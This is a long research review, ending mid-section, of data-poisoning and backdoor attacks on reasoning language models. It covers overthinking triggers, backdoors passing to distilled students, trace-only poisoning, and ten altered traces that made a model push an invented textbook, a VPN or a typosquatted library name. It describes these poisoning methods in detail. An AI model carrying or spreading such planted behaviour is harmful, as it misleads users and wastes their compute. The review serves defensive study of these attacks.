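The delay may be more noticeable than the added cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that a triggered response from a 32-billion-parameter model on four A100 processors takes three to five minutes instead of five to ten seconds, and uses about 26 times as much energy. Enough triggered responses at once would delay other users' requests.

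The practicality of the attack depends largely on who sets off the trigger. Yi and colleagues assume the attacker sends the triggered requests, which is more plausible when the service is free or charges a flat fee than when the attacker would pay for each token. Liu and colleagues also consider a plug-in whose templates insert the trigger phrase into customers' prompts. Li and colleagues use an ordinary request for brevity as a trigger, so honest users set it off. If the responses to a fifth of requests became six times as long, total output would double.

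Li and colleagues studied summaries rather than reasoning traces, but they showed that much less poisoned data can be enough to lengthen a model's output. They added a trigger to only 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary and gave those examples a long summary instead. With neutral trigger phrases, summaries of legal cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as the same model's normal short summaries, and summaries of news articles became 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The same phrases changed length by less than 7% in clean models. These measurements are considerably more reliable than BadThink's because they cover four models, 200 test documents and ten random seeds.

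The opposite backdoor makes a model skip its reasoning. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues planted this backdoor in eight reasoning models. On MATH-500, the trigger cut output length by 82 to 98% and lowered accuracy by 22 to 77% of its normal level.

### Would a student inherit it?

Yi et al. and Liu et al. both fine-tuned the victim model directly on altered traces. Their results show that someone who publishes a poisoned dataset can plant overthinking in a model trained on it, at least when the dataset is small and a tenth or more of it is poisoned. Neither study tested whether a few altered traces in a very large dataset would have the same effect.

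As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a model with an overthinking backdoor passes the habit on when it teaches a second model. The question matters in practice because student models already serve as teachers. For example, the public dataset that Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning contains traces from DeepSeek's 32B student.

If no distillation prompt contains the trigger, the teacher should write traces of normal length, and the student would probably learn little of the backdoor from them, as Mansurov and colleagues found with planted refusals.

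If some prompts contain the trigger, the teacher will write long traces, and their length may make the student learn the behavior more strongly. When 1% of traces are 17 times as long as the rest, they supply about 15% of the tokens in the training loss, whereas a planted one-sentence refusal supplies hardly any. Their length might also expose the attack, because a developer who discards very long traces would remove most of BadThink's, though not BadReasoner's, which are only a few hundred tokens long.

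The student's backdoor might also respond to more than the original trigger. Sumit and colleagues tested a backdoor that made teacher models refuse when a prompt ended with a particular ordinary sentence, which they included in 5% of the distillation prompts. Their Qwen students refused about as reliably as the teachers when that sentence was present. But the students also refused about 27% of the time when the prompt ended with a different sentence about the reply, such as a request for a clear explanation, compared with about 7% for the teachers. BadThink's trigger is a request about how to reason. If it broadened in the same way, a student might overthink whenever a user asked it to be careful, which would use more computation and make the backdoor easier to discover.

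The nearest thing to a second-generation test involves no attacker. R1 tends to write at great length when a question lacks necessary information. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to such questions. The Qwen model then wrote much longer responses to GSM8K problems, and their length differed between complete and incomplete questions, which had not been true of the original model. It also became less likely to decline to answer incomplete questions. So overthinking linked to a feature of the question can pass from teacher to student through text, when the training questions have that feature. Responses to complete questions also grew longer, as one would expect from Yi and colleagues' account of contrast, since all 50 training examples used incomplete questions.

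*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students reproduce a verbose teacher's long traces even when there is no trigger, so a proper test would need a control student trained on a clean teacher's traces.

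## Students copy the length and style of their teacher's reasoning

Students pick up their teacher's reasoning habits during distillation even when nobody has tampered with the teacher or its traces. Researchers have measured this by comparing models before and after ordinary training on another model's traces. The results suggest what a student would learn from a teacher whose fault appears in nearly everything it writes, but they are much weaker evidence about a fault that appears only when a trigger is present.

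### Backtracking

A model backtracks when it stops to question or revise something it has already written. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model that did this constantly on traces that hardly did it at all. The task was to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on them. They then counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider":

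| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 (the training data) | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| After two more rounds, on its own outputs | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 3,934 tokens and about 47 of these phrases per response. After training, its traces averaged fewer than 500 tokens, and most contained none of the phrases. Instructing the trained model to consider alternatives still raised its rate of backtracking from 0.27 to 0.66, but did not improve accuracy.

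The student copied the style of the text it saw, which may differ from how Kimi K3 normally reasons. The researchers asked Kimi K3 for 150 to 300 words under fixed headings and showed it the correct product, so its explanations had little reason to include hesitation. Kimi K3 also reasoned privately before writing each explanation, and the training data left that reasoning out. The prompts used to collect traces therefore have a large influence on the habits that students learn.

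The new style may have made the student more likely to abandon correct answers. When told that a correct answer was wrong, the student abandoned it 31% of the time, compared with 6% when only asked to review it. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student never learned when to revise because its training data rarely showed revision, but they did not test this.

They also haven't checked their phrase list against human judgments, and some entries, such as "rather than", don't necessarily signal backtracking. They measured backtracking only in the 8-billion-parameter student, which they trained once. Still, the drop is far too large to come from a few miscounted phrases, and it doesn't depend on the word "wait" alone. With "wait" left out, the untrained model still backtracked 6.2 times per 1,000 tokens.

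### Length

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, compared three teachers that had answered the same questions about long documents. The researchers had changed names and numbers in the documents so that the teachers could not answer from memory. They trained a separate copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on each teacher's traces and answers, then tested teachers and students on CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 other long-document tasks:

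| Teacher | Teacher's median trace | Student's median trace | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 tokens | 2,936 tokens | 20.9% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,764 tokens | 4,109 tokens | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 tokens | 7,626 tokens | 23.9% | 22.8% |

Each student's median trace length was within 10% of its teacher's. The student trained on Qwen's traces is the best evidence that students learn length from their teachers, because its median more than doubled from 3,026 tokens after training. The GLM-5.2 result adds little, since the untrained student already wrote traces about as long as GLM-5.2's. The students' scores did not rank in the same order as their teachers' scores. Kimi K3 scored highest among the teachers, but its student scored lowest, though only by a tenth of a point.

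Wu and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 can solve these tasks in few tokens, while its student copied the short reasoning but wasn't capable enough to solve them that way. In one role-playing task, the instructions required a gruff reply to personal questions. Kimi K3's student wrote a 155-token trace and overlooked the rule. The Qwen teacher's student wrote a 408-token trace, checked the rules one at a time and followed this one. One example isn't enough to establish the explanation, and the Qwen teacher may also have done better because it came from the same model family as the student.

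Later training can change a copied length. After reinforcement learning, the median trace of the Qwen teacher's student grew from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens.

Teachers differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, so it helps to compare students of the same teacher. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes students trained on the same traces after researchers cut 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the tokens. On GSM8K, these students wrote an average of 189, 161, 148 and 134 tokens, respectively. Cutting 30% of the tokens from the training traces thus made the student's traces 29% shorter.

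Students can match their teacher's typical trace length without learning when to write more. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares DeepSeek's R1 and its six distilled students on problems for which earlier researchers had measured how long people took. R1 tended to write longer traces for problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students, lower than the 0.53 for similar models without the distillation. The students' traces were close to R1's in overall length, but their variation in length from problem to problem was no more like R1's than that of the undistilled models.

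The paper concludes that students lengthen their outputs by a factor of about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. That figure comes from a line fitted to averages of tokens divided by accuracy, so it does not show that every trace grew by the same factor. The undistilled models were also instruction-tuned relatives of the students, so they are an imperfect baseline for the students before distillation.

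### Which sentences matter

A distilled model's trace mixes the teacher's habits with its own. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined distilled models' responses to new test questions. For each sentence, they calculated the probability that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student would write it at that point. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. If the teacher and original student gave it similar probabilities but the distilled student's was different, usually higher, they concluded that training had strengthened an existing habit.

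These two kinds of sentence together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Sentences attributed to the teacher were most common near the start, where models often analyze the question and plan. Some of what looks like copying is therefore the student doing more of what it could already do. But the method compares probabilities, so it cannot identify which training examples produced a sentence.

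Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, looked inside the models instead. As a language model reads or writes, components called attention heads give different weights to different parts of the earlier text. Some heads keep returning to a few sentences, often ones that state a plan or express doubt. The researchers selected these heads, a set *R*, separately in each model and scored sentence *j* by the attention it receives from sentences well after it:

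$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R}\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i \in D_j} A^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad D_j=\{\,i : i > j+4\,\}$$

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from sentence *i* to sentence *j* in head *h*. The minimum distance excludes attention that a sentence receives just because it is nearby.

The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, itself a student of R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both read the same 128 teacher traces, and the researchers compared their scores before and after the student's training:

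| Measure of agreement | MATH, before | MATH, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the five top sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

MATH contains competition mathematics, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The overlap is the number of sentences on both top-five lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share *k* sentences, the overlap is *k*/(10 − *k*), so the rise corresponds to an increase from roughly 2.5 to 2.9 shared sentences on MATH and from roughly 1.9 to 2.4 on MMLU.

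Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, and use this result to motivate a method that removes such sentences to deter copying. But they call the experiment a first sanity check, and the effect is small. The two models mostly agreed before any distillation, probably because some sentences matter to any competent reader. The experiment also had no control student trained on other reasoning text, so general practice with mathematical traces might have caused the increase in agreement. And because both models read the teacher's traces, the test does not show how the student uses its own traces.

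### Correct traces that continue too long

A teacher model can reach a well-supported conclusion and then keep checking it for pages of its reasoning trace. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extra checking affects the student.

They collected 4,780 correct traces from Qwen and DeepSeek models and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model mark where each could stop. This editor could delete the end of the reasoning but could not rewrite anything, and the final answer stayed in place. The researchers then trained students on either the original or the shortened traces. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

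| Student and source of traces | Score, original | Score, shortened | Output length, original | Output length, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen | 36.3% | 45.7% | 3,479 | 1,906 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek | 41.1% | 49.8% | 4,967 | 1,942 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen | 81.4% | 83.5% | 520 | 499 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek | 81.3% | 83.3% | 511 | 443 |

Cutting the excess made the Llama student much more accurate and shortened its outputs by 45 to 61%. The Qwen student's gains are too small to mean much. They come mostly from AMC23, a 40-problem competition set on which the student solved three more problems in one case and two more in the other. The student's score on one of the larger benchmarks fell slightly.

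The Qwen student is also an exception to the pattern of students copying their teacher's length. After training on the same verbose original traces as the Llama student, it wrote only about 500 tokens per response, while the Llama student wrote thousands. The reason is unclear.

Shortening alone did not produce the Llama student's gains. When the researchers cut the DeepSeek traces at random places, removing about as much text on average as the editor had, the student's score fell from 41.1% with the uncut traces to 29.0%. Random cuts can remove steps that the solution needs. He and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the editor's cuts, and the student scored 49.3% with the traces it shortened, nearly as high as with the editor's.

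They also fed the reasoning to a separate model. For that model, the correct final answer became more probable as they supplied more of the retained reasoning, then less probable again as they added the removed checking.

The students appear to have picked up their teacher's habit of continuing to reason. The researchers' detector marked about 52% of sentences as removable in GSM8K outputs from the student trained on original traces, compared with 24% for the student trained on the editor's shortened ones. The detector was trained on the same editor's decisions, so it is not an independent measure. In one example, the student trained on original traces calculated that a driver was 315 miles from home, then 175 miles, and kept comparing the two results until it ran out of tokens, without finding its mistake. The correct answer was 45 miles.

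He and colleagues caution that the editor's cuts do not establish which text is harmful. They trained only on mathematical traces, so the effect may differ in other subjects.

### Constant habits and triggered habits

The training loss helps explain why common habits pass on so reliably. Suppose a share *f* of the traces contain some habit and nothing in the question predicts which ones. If the student shows the habit with probability *p*, this choice adds on average

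$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

to the loss, which is smallest when *p* = *f*. The student does best by matching the frequency in the data. In the chemistry experiment, 10.6% of the training traces backtracked, and so did 12.6% of the student's.

If someone made a teacher verbose on all inputs, its *f* would be close to 1, so its students would probably be verbose too. This would not require a trigger, and filtering for correct answers would not remove the excess length. But the developer could easily notice the problem, because nearly every trace would be long.

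To copy a triggered behavior, the student has to learn to show it often when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent. If a few distillation prompts contain the trigger, the student might learn to connect the trigger with the behavior, become slightly more verbose on everything, or barely change. The measurements of ordinary habits cannot distinguish these outcomes because they mostly compare averages over all questions.

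R1's students were poor at copying which problems their teacher wrote more about. A planted overthinking habit might still pass on, because a fixed trigger phrase in the prompt may be much easier to learn to recognize than the difficulty of a problem, which a model has to judge.

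## An attack that altered only the reasoning and rarely changed the answer

An attacker might want to change a model's answers without putting any wrong answers in the training data. Foerster and colleagues tried this in September 2025. They altered only the reasoning traces, making them drift from one problem to another, and left every question and final answer unchanged. The model learned to drift in the same way, but it usually still answered the original question.

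### What the altered examples taught

The main experiment used four problems that involve finding the remainder when a large product is divided by 1,000. In one, the product is the factorial of x, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to x. In the other three, it is the product of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers.

When x = 8, the factorial is 40,320, so the remainder is 320. The first eight Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21) multiply to 65,520, so the remainder is 520. In an altered example, the question is about the factorial, and the trace starts with that problem. It then switches to the Fibonacci problem, based on a false claim that the two are equivalent, and solves that instead. The final answer is still the correct one for the factorial.

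Other examples linked Fibonacci to Lucas and Lucas to Mersenne in the same way, but no example contained more than one link, so someone reading the dataset would find only separate traces with one odd jump each. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would combine the links by itself and get from a factorial problem to a Mersenne problem.

The researchers added between 60 and 210 altered examples to s1, a public dataset of 1,000 reasoning examples, so 5.7% to 17.4% of the combined data was poisoned. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. A clean model trained on s1 had written the material for the altered traces, so their style matched such a model's normal output.

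The altered traces had to contain a lot of misdirected work. In an earlier version, the traces only mentioned the second problem and included a promise to return to it, which had no effect with up to 40 examples per link. The model began to drift only when the traces included a long solution to the second problem. This came from trial and error rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the solution mattered more than the one false sentence.

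### Most traces drifted, but few answers did

The researchers tested the model on 400 questions, 100 for each problem, with values of x that were not in the training data. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer as diverted only if it was recognizably about the wrong problem.

| Altered examples | Poisoning rate | Traces diverted | Answers diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
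| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% |

At the highest dose, 255 traces ended on the wrong problem, but only 56 answers were about it. The count of 255 understates how well the model learned the links, because no link led away from the Mersenne problem. Excluding the 100 questions on that problem, 85% of traces ended on the wrong problem.

The model rarely followed more than one link in a row. Across the runs, it followed two links on at most 6% of the relevant questions and three on at most 3%. At the highest dose, 3 of the 100 factorial traces reached the Lucas problem and none reached the Mersenne problem.

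The model also made jumps that no example had taught. It sometimes followed a link backward, and it went from factorials to Fermat numbers six times. In other traces, it named one sequence and used the definition of another. It had apparently learned both the specific links and a loose habit of swapping a problem for a similar-sounding one.

The attack also diverted many more traces than answers on two sets of programming problems. With 210 altered examples, it diverted 41.25% of traces and 9.25% of answers in one set, and 35.75% of traces and 8.25% of answers in the other.

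The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the contrast between the reasoning and the answers. Foerster and colleagues describe answers that returned to the original problem but used the number from the diverted trace, and these did not count as diverted. At the highest dose, 68% of answers to the four mathematical problems were correct, 14% were diverted, and the remaining 18% were wrong in some other way. In the programming sets, more than 40% of answers were neither correct nor counted as diverted. Without a clean model's accuracy on the same questions, it's hard to tell how many of these errors came from the altered traces.

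A correct answer is also weak evidence of recovery on the factorial questions. From x = 15 onward, the factorial and the Fibonacci product are both divisible by 1,000, so both remainders are 0. Only 14 positive values of x are below 15, so if the 100 factorial questions all used different values, at least 86 had the same answer as the Fibonacci problem. On those questions, a model that switched to the Fibonacci problem and never returned would still have been right. Foerster and colleagues chose the problems partly for this overlap, because it makes the backdoor harder to notice. The other links don't have this problem, because the Lucas and Mersenne products never leave a remainder of 0.

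### Benchmark scores

Foerster and colleagues also ran three standard benchmarks to see whether the poisoning had reduced the model's general performance. They used the original s1 model as the clean reference. They trained their own clean version with a method that needs less compute, and they describe it as similarly good.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original s1 | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
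| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 50.0% | 23.3–36.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 56.6% | 54.5–59.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 92.6% | 87.2–90.8% |

On AIME24, which has 30 questions, the number of correct answers fell from 15 to between 7 and 11. That is a large drop, but a model that gets 10 of 30 right could plausibly have a true success rate between about 19% and 51%, so a single run isn't enough to distinguish it from the original.

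But all the poisoned models fell short, which is less likely to be luck. The poisoning probably wasn't the reason, because the drop did not grow with the number of altered examples. A model trained with only 30 altered examples scored 30.0% on AIME24 and had one of the two lowest MATH-500 scores, while one trained with 180 scored 36.6% on AIME24. The cheaper training method, or some other difference from the original s1 run, could have lowered all the scores.

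### Self-correction, or a separate answer

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations for why so few answers changed. The first is that the model corrects itself while reasoning, sometimes without comment. In one trace about the factorial of 40, it worked through 40 Fibonacci numbers, then went back to the factorial and solved it.

The model openly discussed the discrepancy much less often, in 17 of 680 traces (2.5%), and doing so did not always help. In the paper's example, the model worked out 520 for the Fibonacci problem, noticed that the question asked about the factorial of 8, and correctly calculated 320. It then blamed the user for the false claim that the two problems were equivalent, speculated about a bad translation from Chinese, and settled on 520.

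Self-correction in the trace also cannot explain the gap between 63.75% and 14%, because a trace that returned to the original problem did not count as diverted. The gap comes from responses whose traces ended on the wrong problem, so whatever kept those answers from changing must have happened after the trace ended.

The second explanation fits better. The model writes its trace and its answer in separate blocks, each opened by a special marker, and Foerster and colleagues suggest that the answer block's marker makes the model switch back to the original problem. In one response, the trace drifted through three links, but the answer block started again on the original problem, counting the trailing zeros of 59 factorial. Some responses contained extra markers by mistake, and the model tended to change problems at each one.

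To test this idea, the researchers inserted a marker of their own, a short string of random characters, where the second problem began in the altered traces. At the highest dose, 63.75% of traces were diverted with the marker and 50% without it. When they also placed the marker at the start of the answers in the training data, the share of diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%, although slightly fewer traces were diverted. With 120 altered examples, the share of diverted answers rose from 4.5% to 8.25%. The paper reports an improvement of up to 165%, but 8.25% is 165% of the 5% found with no marker at all, so the increase is 65%.

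These results support the idea that markers can switch the model between problems, though each comes from one training run and the larger increase is 21 answers out of 400. Attention measurements provide weaker evidence. In ten responses, the added marker received about three times as much of the model's attention as an average token, but an ordinary line break received about two and a half times as much as average.

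### Does reasoning make a model robust?

Foerster and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning models may have an emergent robustness to this kind of backdoor. But they also raise the possibility that the training data taught the model to keep its answers clean.

Every altered example pairs a diverted trace with a correct answer, and the training loss falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Suppose the correct answer is 320. If the model relies on the trace and gives 320 a probability of only 5%, that adds about 3 to the loss. If it works from the question instead and gives 320 a probability of 95%, that adds about 0.05. The altered examples therefore reward the model for disregarding a diverted trace. When both problems have the answer 0, this reward can come only from the wording around the number.

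The best evidence for this reading is a variation the researchers ran themselves, in which they changed the answers as well as the traces for the last link but left the answers for the first two links clean. On test questions for the last link, 84% of answers were diverted, while the average for the first two stayed at 14%. The same model, with the same ability to reason, gave diverted or clean answers depending on what its training examples had shown.

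Much simpler models also learn to give right answers after wrong traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about short texts, training them on traces that used the wrong facts but ended in the right answer. On questions about overlapping dates, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.9% after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On two other datasets, wrong traces lowered scores by about 5 to 8 points in three of four comparisons and made little difference in the fourth. The traces were a few dozen words long, which left the models almost no room to correct themselves.

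Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) also found that the answer mattered more than the trace. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, corrupting traces and answers separately or together. Wrong traces with right answers did the least damage, and right traces with wrong answers did the most, even more than wrong traces with wrong answers.

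A model can disregard a bad trace only if it can solve the problem without a trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems, pairing each question and its correct answer with the trace of an unrelated problem. The models still answered 82% of new problems correctly. They solved nearly all problems of up to four steps but only 20% of those with fifteen steps. On the fifteen-step problems, a model trained on proper traces solved 98.8%, and always answering 0 would have scored about 15%.

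Foerster and colleagues' factorial questions are at the easy end of this range. For most values of x, the model only needs to notice that the factorial ends in at least three zeros, which takes a line or two in the answer block. On a problem that needs thousands of tokens of work, the model could not start again and finish in a few lines, and a diverted trace might do much more harm.

Training on clean answers is not the whole explanation, though, because models that have never seen a poisoned trace can also recover from bad reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, planted one error in its written steps, and made it continue from there. This is how often the error led to a wrong answer:

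| Model | Grade-school mathematics | General knowledge | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two models were not trained to reason at length, but on easy mathematics they usually reached the right answer despite the error, mostly without mentioning it. Ignoring a faulty step is therefore normal on easy problems. The errors did much more damage on harder problems, although human reviewers found that the automatic scoring overstated the rates in the last column.

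The DeepSeek student's low rates may not show that reasoning protects a model. Jia and Mu planted its errors in the steps after the trace, so the model had presumably already worked the problem out correctly. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, the errors were in the trace itself.

Other researchers have planted errors inside the trace and found that models can correct some of them, though this ability varies between models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* tested reasoning models from several families and found that a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4%, while one large Qwen model was unaffected. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested could correct some planted errors, but that all except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial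 Self-Play* (2026) describes self-correction as an incidental result of rewarding models for correct answers, and warns that misleading context can still make them fail badly.

Reasoning also gives little protection against attacks in general. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi found that malicious prompts succeeded 42.51% of the time against reasoning models and 45.53% of the time against similar models that do not reason at length. These attacks came through the prompt instead of the training data, so the result is only weak evidence about poisoned traces.

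A fairly simple test could separate the two accounts. Researchers could give the same diverted traces to the clean s1 model, which has never trained on such examples, and let it write only the answer. If it answered the original question as often as the poisoned model did, ordinary training would be enough to explain the recovery. If it followed the trace, the altered examples had taught the poisoned model to disregard its reasoning. Foerster and colleagues do not report such a test. Until someone runs it, their result is good evidence that this attack is weak but poor evidence that reasoning models resist poisoned traces in general, especially since answers do follow the traces in some other experiments.

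## Ten altered traces that changed answers on another subject

In January 2026, Chaudhari and colleagues published an attack in which they altered ten of the 1,000 reasoning traces in s1K, a public dataset, and left every question and final answer unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset recommended an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of its answers to questions about study materials. Four of the researchers had also worked on *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), in which far more altered examples in the same dataset had changed few answers.

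### Blending a book into a chemistry trace

The altered examples began as ordinary organic chemistry problems. One asks which of three compounds (an iodide, a bromide or a chloride) works best in a certain reaction. The correct answer is the iodide.

The planted material came from a model's traces on separate questions about the subject the attacker wants to influence. For the textbook, the researchers asked a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 questions about how to study organic chemistry and told it to recommend the book. They then combined each resulting trace with the trace of one chemistry problem.

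They tried two ways of doing this. One was to append the planted trace to the chemistry trace with a linking sentence. In the example with the three compounds, the reasoning about the problem is followed by a question about solvents that nobody asked and praise for a chapter of the invented book. Appending the planted trace makes the whole trace much longer and changes the subject abruptly.

The other way is to have a language model rewrite both traces as one. The rewritten trace applies a principle from the invented book to the three compounds and concludes that the iodide is best. The chemistry is still correct, and the book seems to have helped solve the problem. Rewriting requires an extra model call for each trace, but the attacker can control the length and the result is harder to detect.

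In another version, the researchers planted a subject much further from chemistry: a recommendation for a commercial VPN, which encrypts internet traffic and hides the user's IP address. One rewritten trace compares choosing reagents carefully to protecting research data, mentions the need for security when using chemical databases, and then returns to the three compounds.

### How often the planted content appeared

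The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on each poisoned dataset. They then asked it 100 new questions about the target subject and counted the responses that contained the planted content:

| Planted content | Altered traces | Appended | Rewritten | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chemistry textbook | 10 on chemistry | 78.7% | 79.0% | 0% |
| False claim about aromatic molecules | 10 on chemistry | 34.3% | 43.0% | 0% |
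| VPN recommendation | 10 on chemistry | not reported | 69.0% | not reported |
| False claim that a VPN gives complete anonymity | 10 on chemistry | not reported | 22.0% | not reported |
| Wrong import in web-scraping code | 200 on programming | not reported | 98% | not reported |

Aromatic molecules have an unusually stable ring of atoms, and benzene is the standard example. The false claim was that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic. Before training, the model showed none of the first four behaviors on any test question.

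The code test used a different dataset, in which the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, none of which were web scraping tasks (collecting data from web pages by program). The planted traces loaded a library whose name differs by one digit from a popular real one. If an attacker published malicious software under the wrong name, anyone who installed the library named in the generated code would get it. In the trace for one response, the model wrote that people sometimes use the real name, then stated that the wrong one was the latest version.

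The results for the textbook and the aromatic molecules are averages over three training runs, which varied by only about two percentage points. But with 100 test questions, a measured rate of 69% is compatible with a true rate between about 59% and 78%. So the textbook's lead over the VPN recommendation could be partly chance, but the gaps between recommendations and false claims are much too large to be due to chance.

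The 0% on other subjects comes from 100 questions on topics such as physics and mathematics, so the true rate is probably below about 3%. The researchers reported this check only for the two chemistry targets. It is unclear how well the VPN recommendation or the wrong import stayed within its subject. A test of whether the VPN also appeared in answers to chemistry problems would be particularly useful, since the altered traces mentioned it in their solutions to such problems.

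For recommendations, a response counted as a success if it mentioned the product, so a success did not always mean that the user got bad advice. For example, when a user asked about privacy on a monitored work laptop, the poisoned model suggested using a VPN provided by the company and keeping the advertised service for personal devices.

The false claim about aromatic molecules could also lead to a correct conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly said that cyclooctatetraene, a ring of eight carbon atoms, is not aromatic, but it gave the planted reason. In another, it wrongly said that the cyclopentadienyl anion, a ring of five carbon atoms, is not aromatic.

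### Dose, model size and thinking time

A model trained on the clean dataset never produced the planted content, while one trained with 2% of the traces altered produced it more than 80% of the time. Raising the altered share from 1% to 2% therefore added little. The success rate also rose sharply over the first passes through the data and leveled off after three or four.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that larger models learned the behavior better. They didn't test models above 14 billion parameters or from other families, so it is unknown whether the trend holds for those.

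Letting the model reason for longer did not remove the recommendation, which appeared in about 80% of responses at every limit on trace length. The false claim's success rate fell by 12 percentage points as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 tokens and above. The researchers interpret this as the model correcting the error and then reasoning its way back to it. A 12-point change on 100 questions could also be mostly noise.

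Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, likewise found that longer reasoning did little to weaken false beliefs acquired in training. They trained Qwen3-32B on documents that presented a false fact as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, then tried four ways of making it reason longer, with instructions to look for contradictions. None consistently weakened the false belief, at least up to 1,200 tokens. Once the model had settled on a belief in its trace, true or false, it rarely changed course. A planted claim that appears early in the trace may therefore survive extensive later checking.

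### Further training removed little of it

A developer who trains a model on a poisoned dataset may later train it on other data. To see whether this removes the planted behavior, Chaudhari and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model three more passes of training on a clean dataset the same size as the poisoned one. The attack's success rate went from 81% to 80%. When they mixed the clean examples with the poisoned dataset, it rose to 83%, which is unsurprising because the model saw the altered traces again.

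They also tried preference training, in which a model sees better and worse solutions to the same problem and learns to favor the better ones. For reasons of cost, they did this only with the 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 mathematics examples:

| Model with 3 billion parameters | Attack success | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned training | 60% | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| After one pass of preference training | 56% | 61.8% | 31.3% |
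| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% | 30.3% |

After preference training, the planted behavior was 15% less frequent, but the model's score on MATH-500 had fallen by 20%. The training seems to have damaged the model in general, weakening the planted behavior as a side effect.

In these tests, the behavior persisted after training on unrelated material, but this is a fairly weak test of persistence. Nothing in a response to a mathematics problem trains the model to stop recommending a VPN to people who ask about privacy. Clean examples on the target subject might work much better, but a developer who doesn't know the target would have to cover many subjects. The researchers likewise conclude that removing the behavior without harming the model's reasoning would take specialized preference data.

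### The benchmark gains came from the clean reasoning

Chaudhari and colleagues emphasize that the poisoned models also improved on standard benchmarks, which would encourage developers to adopt the dataset. But they measured the improvement against Qwen2.5-14B before any training on reasoning traces. Of the 1,000 examples, 990 were clean and the other ten still had correct answers, so the models would probably have improved a lot even without the attack.

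An outside experiment provides a better comparison. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the same model on s1K-1.1, a version of the dataset with traces from R1 and no planted material:

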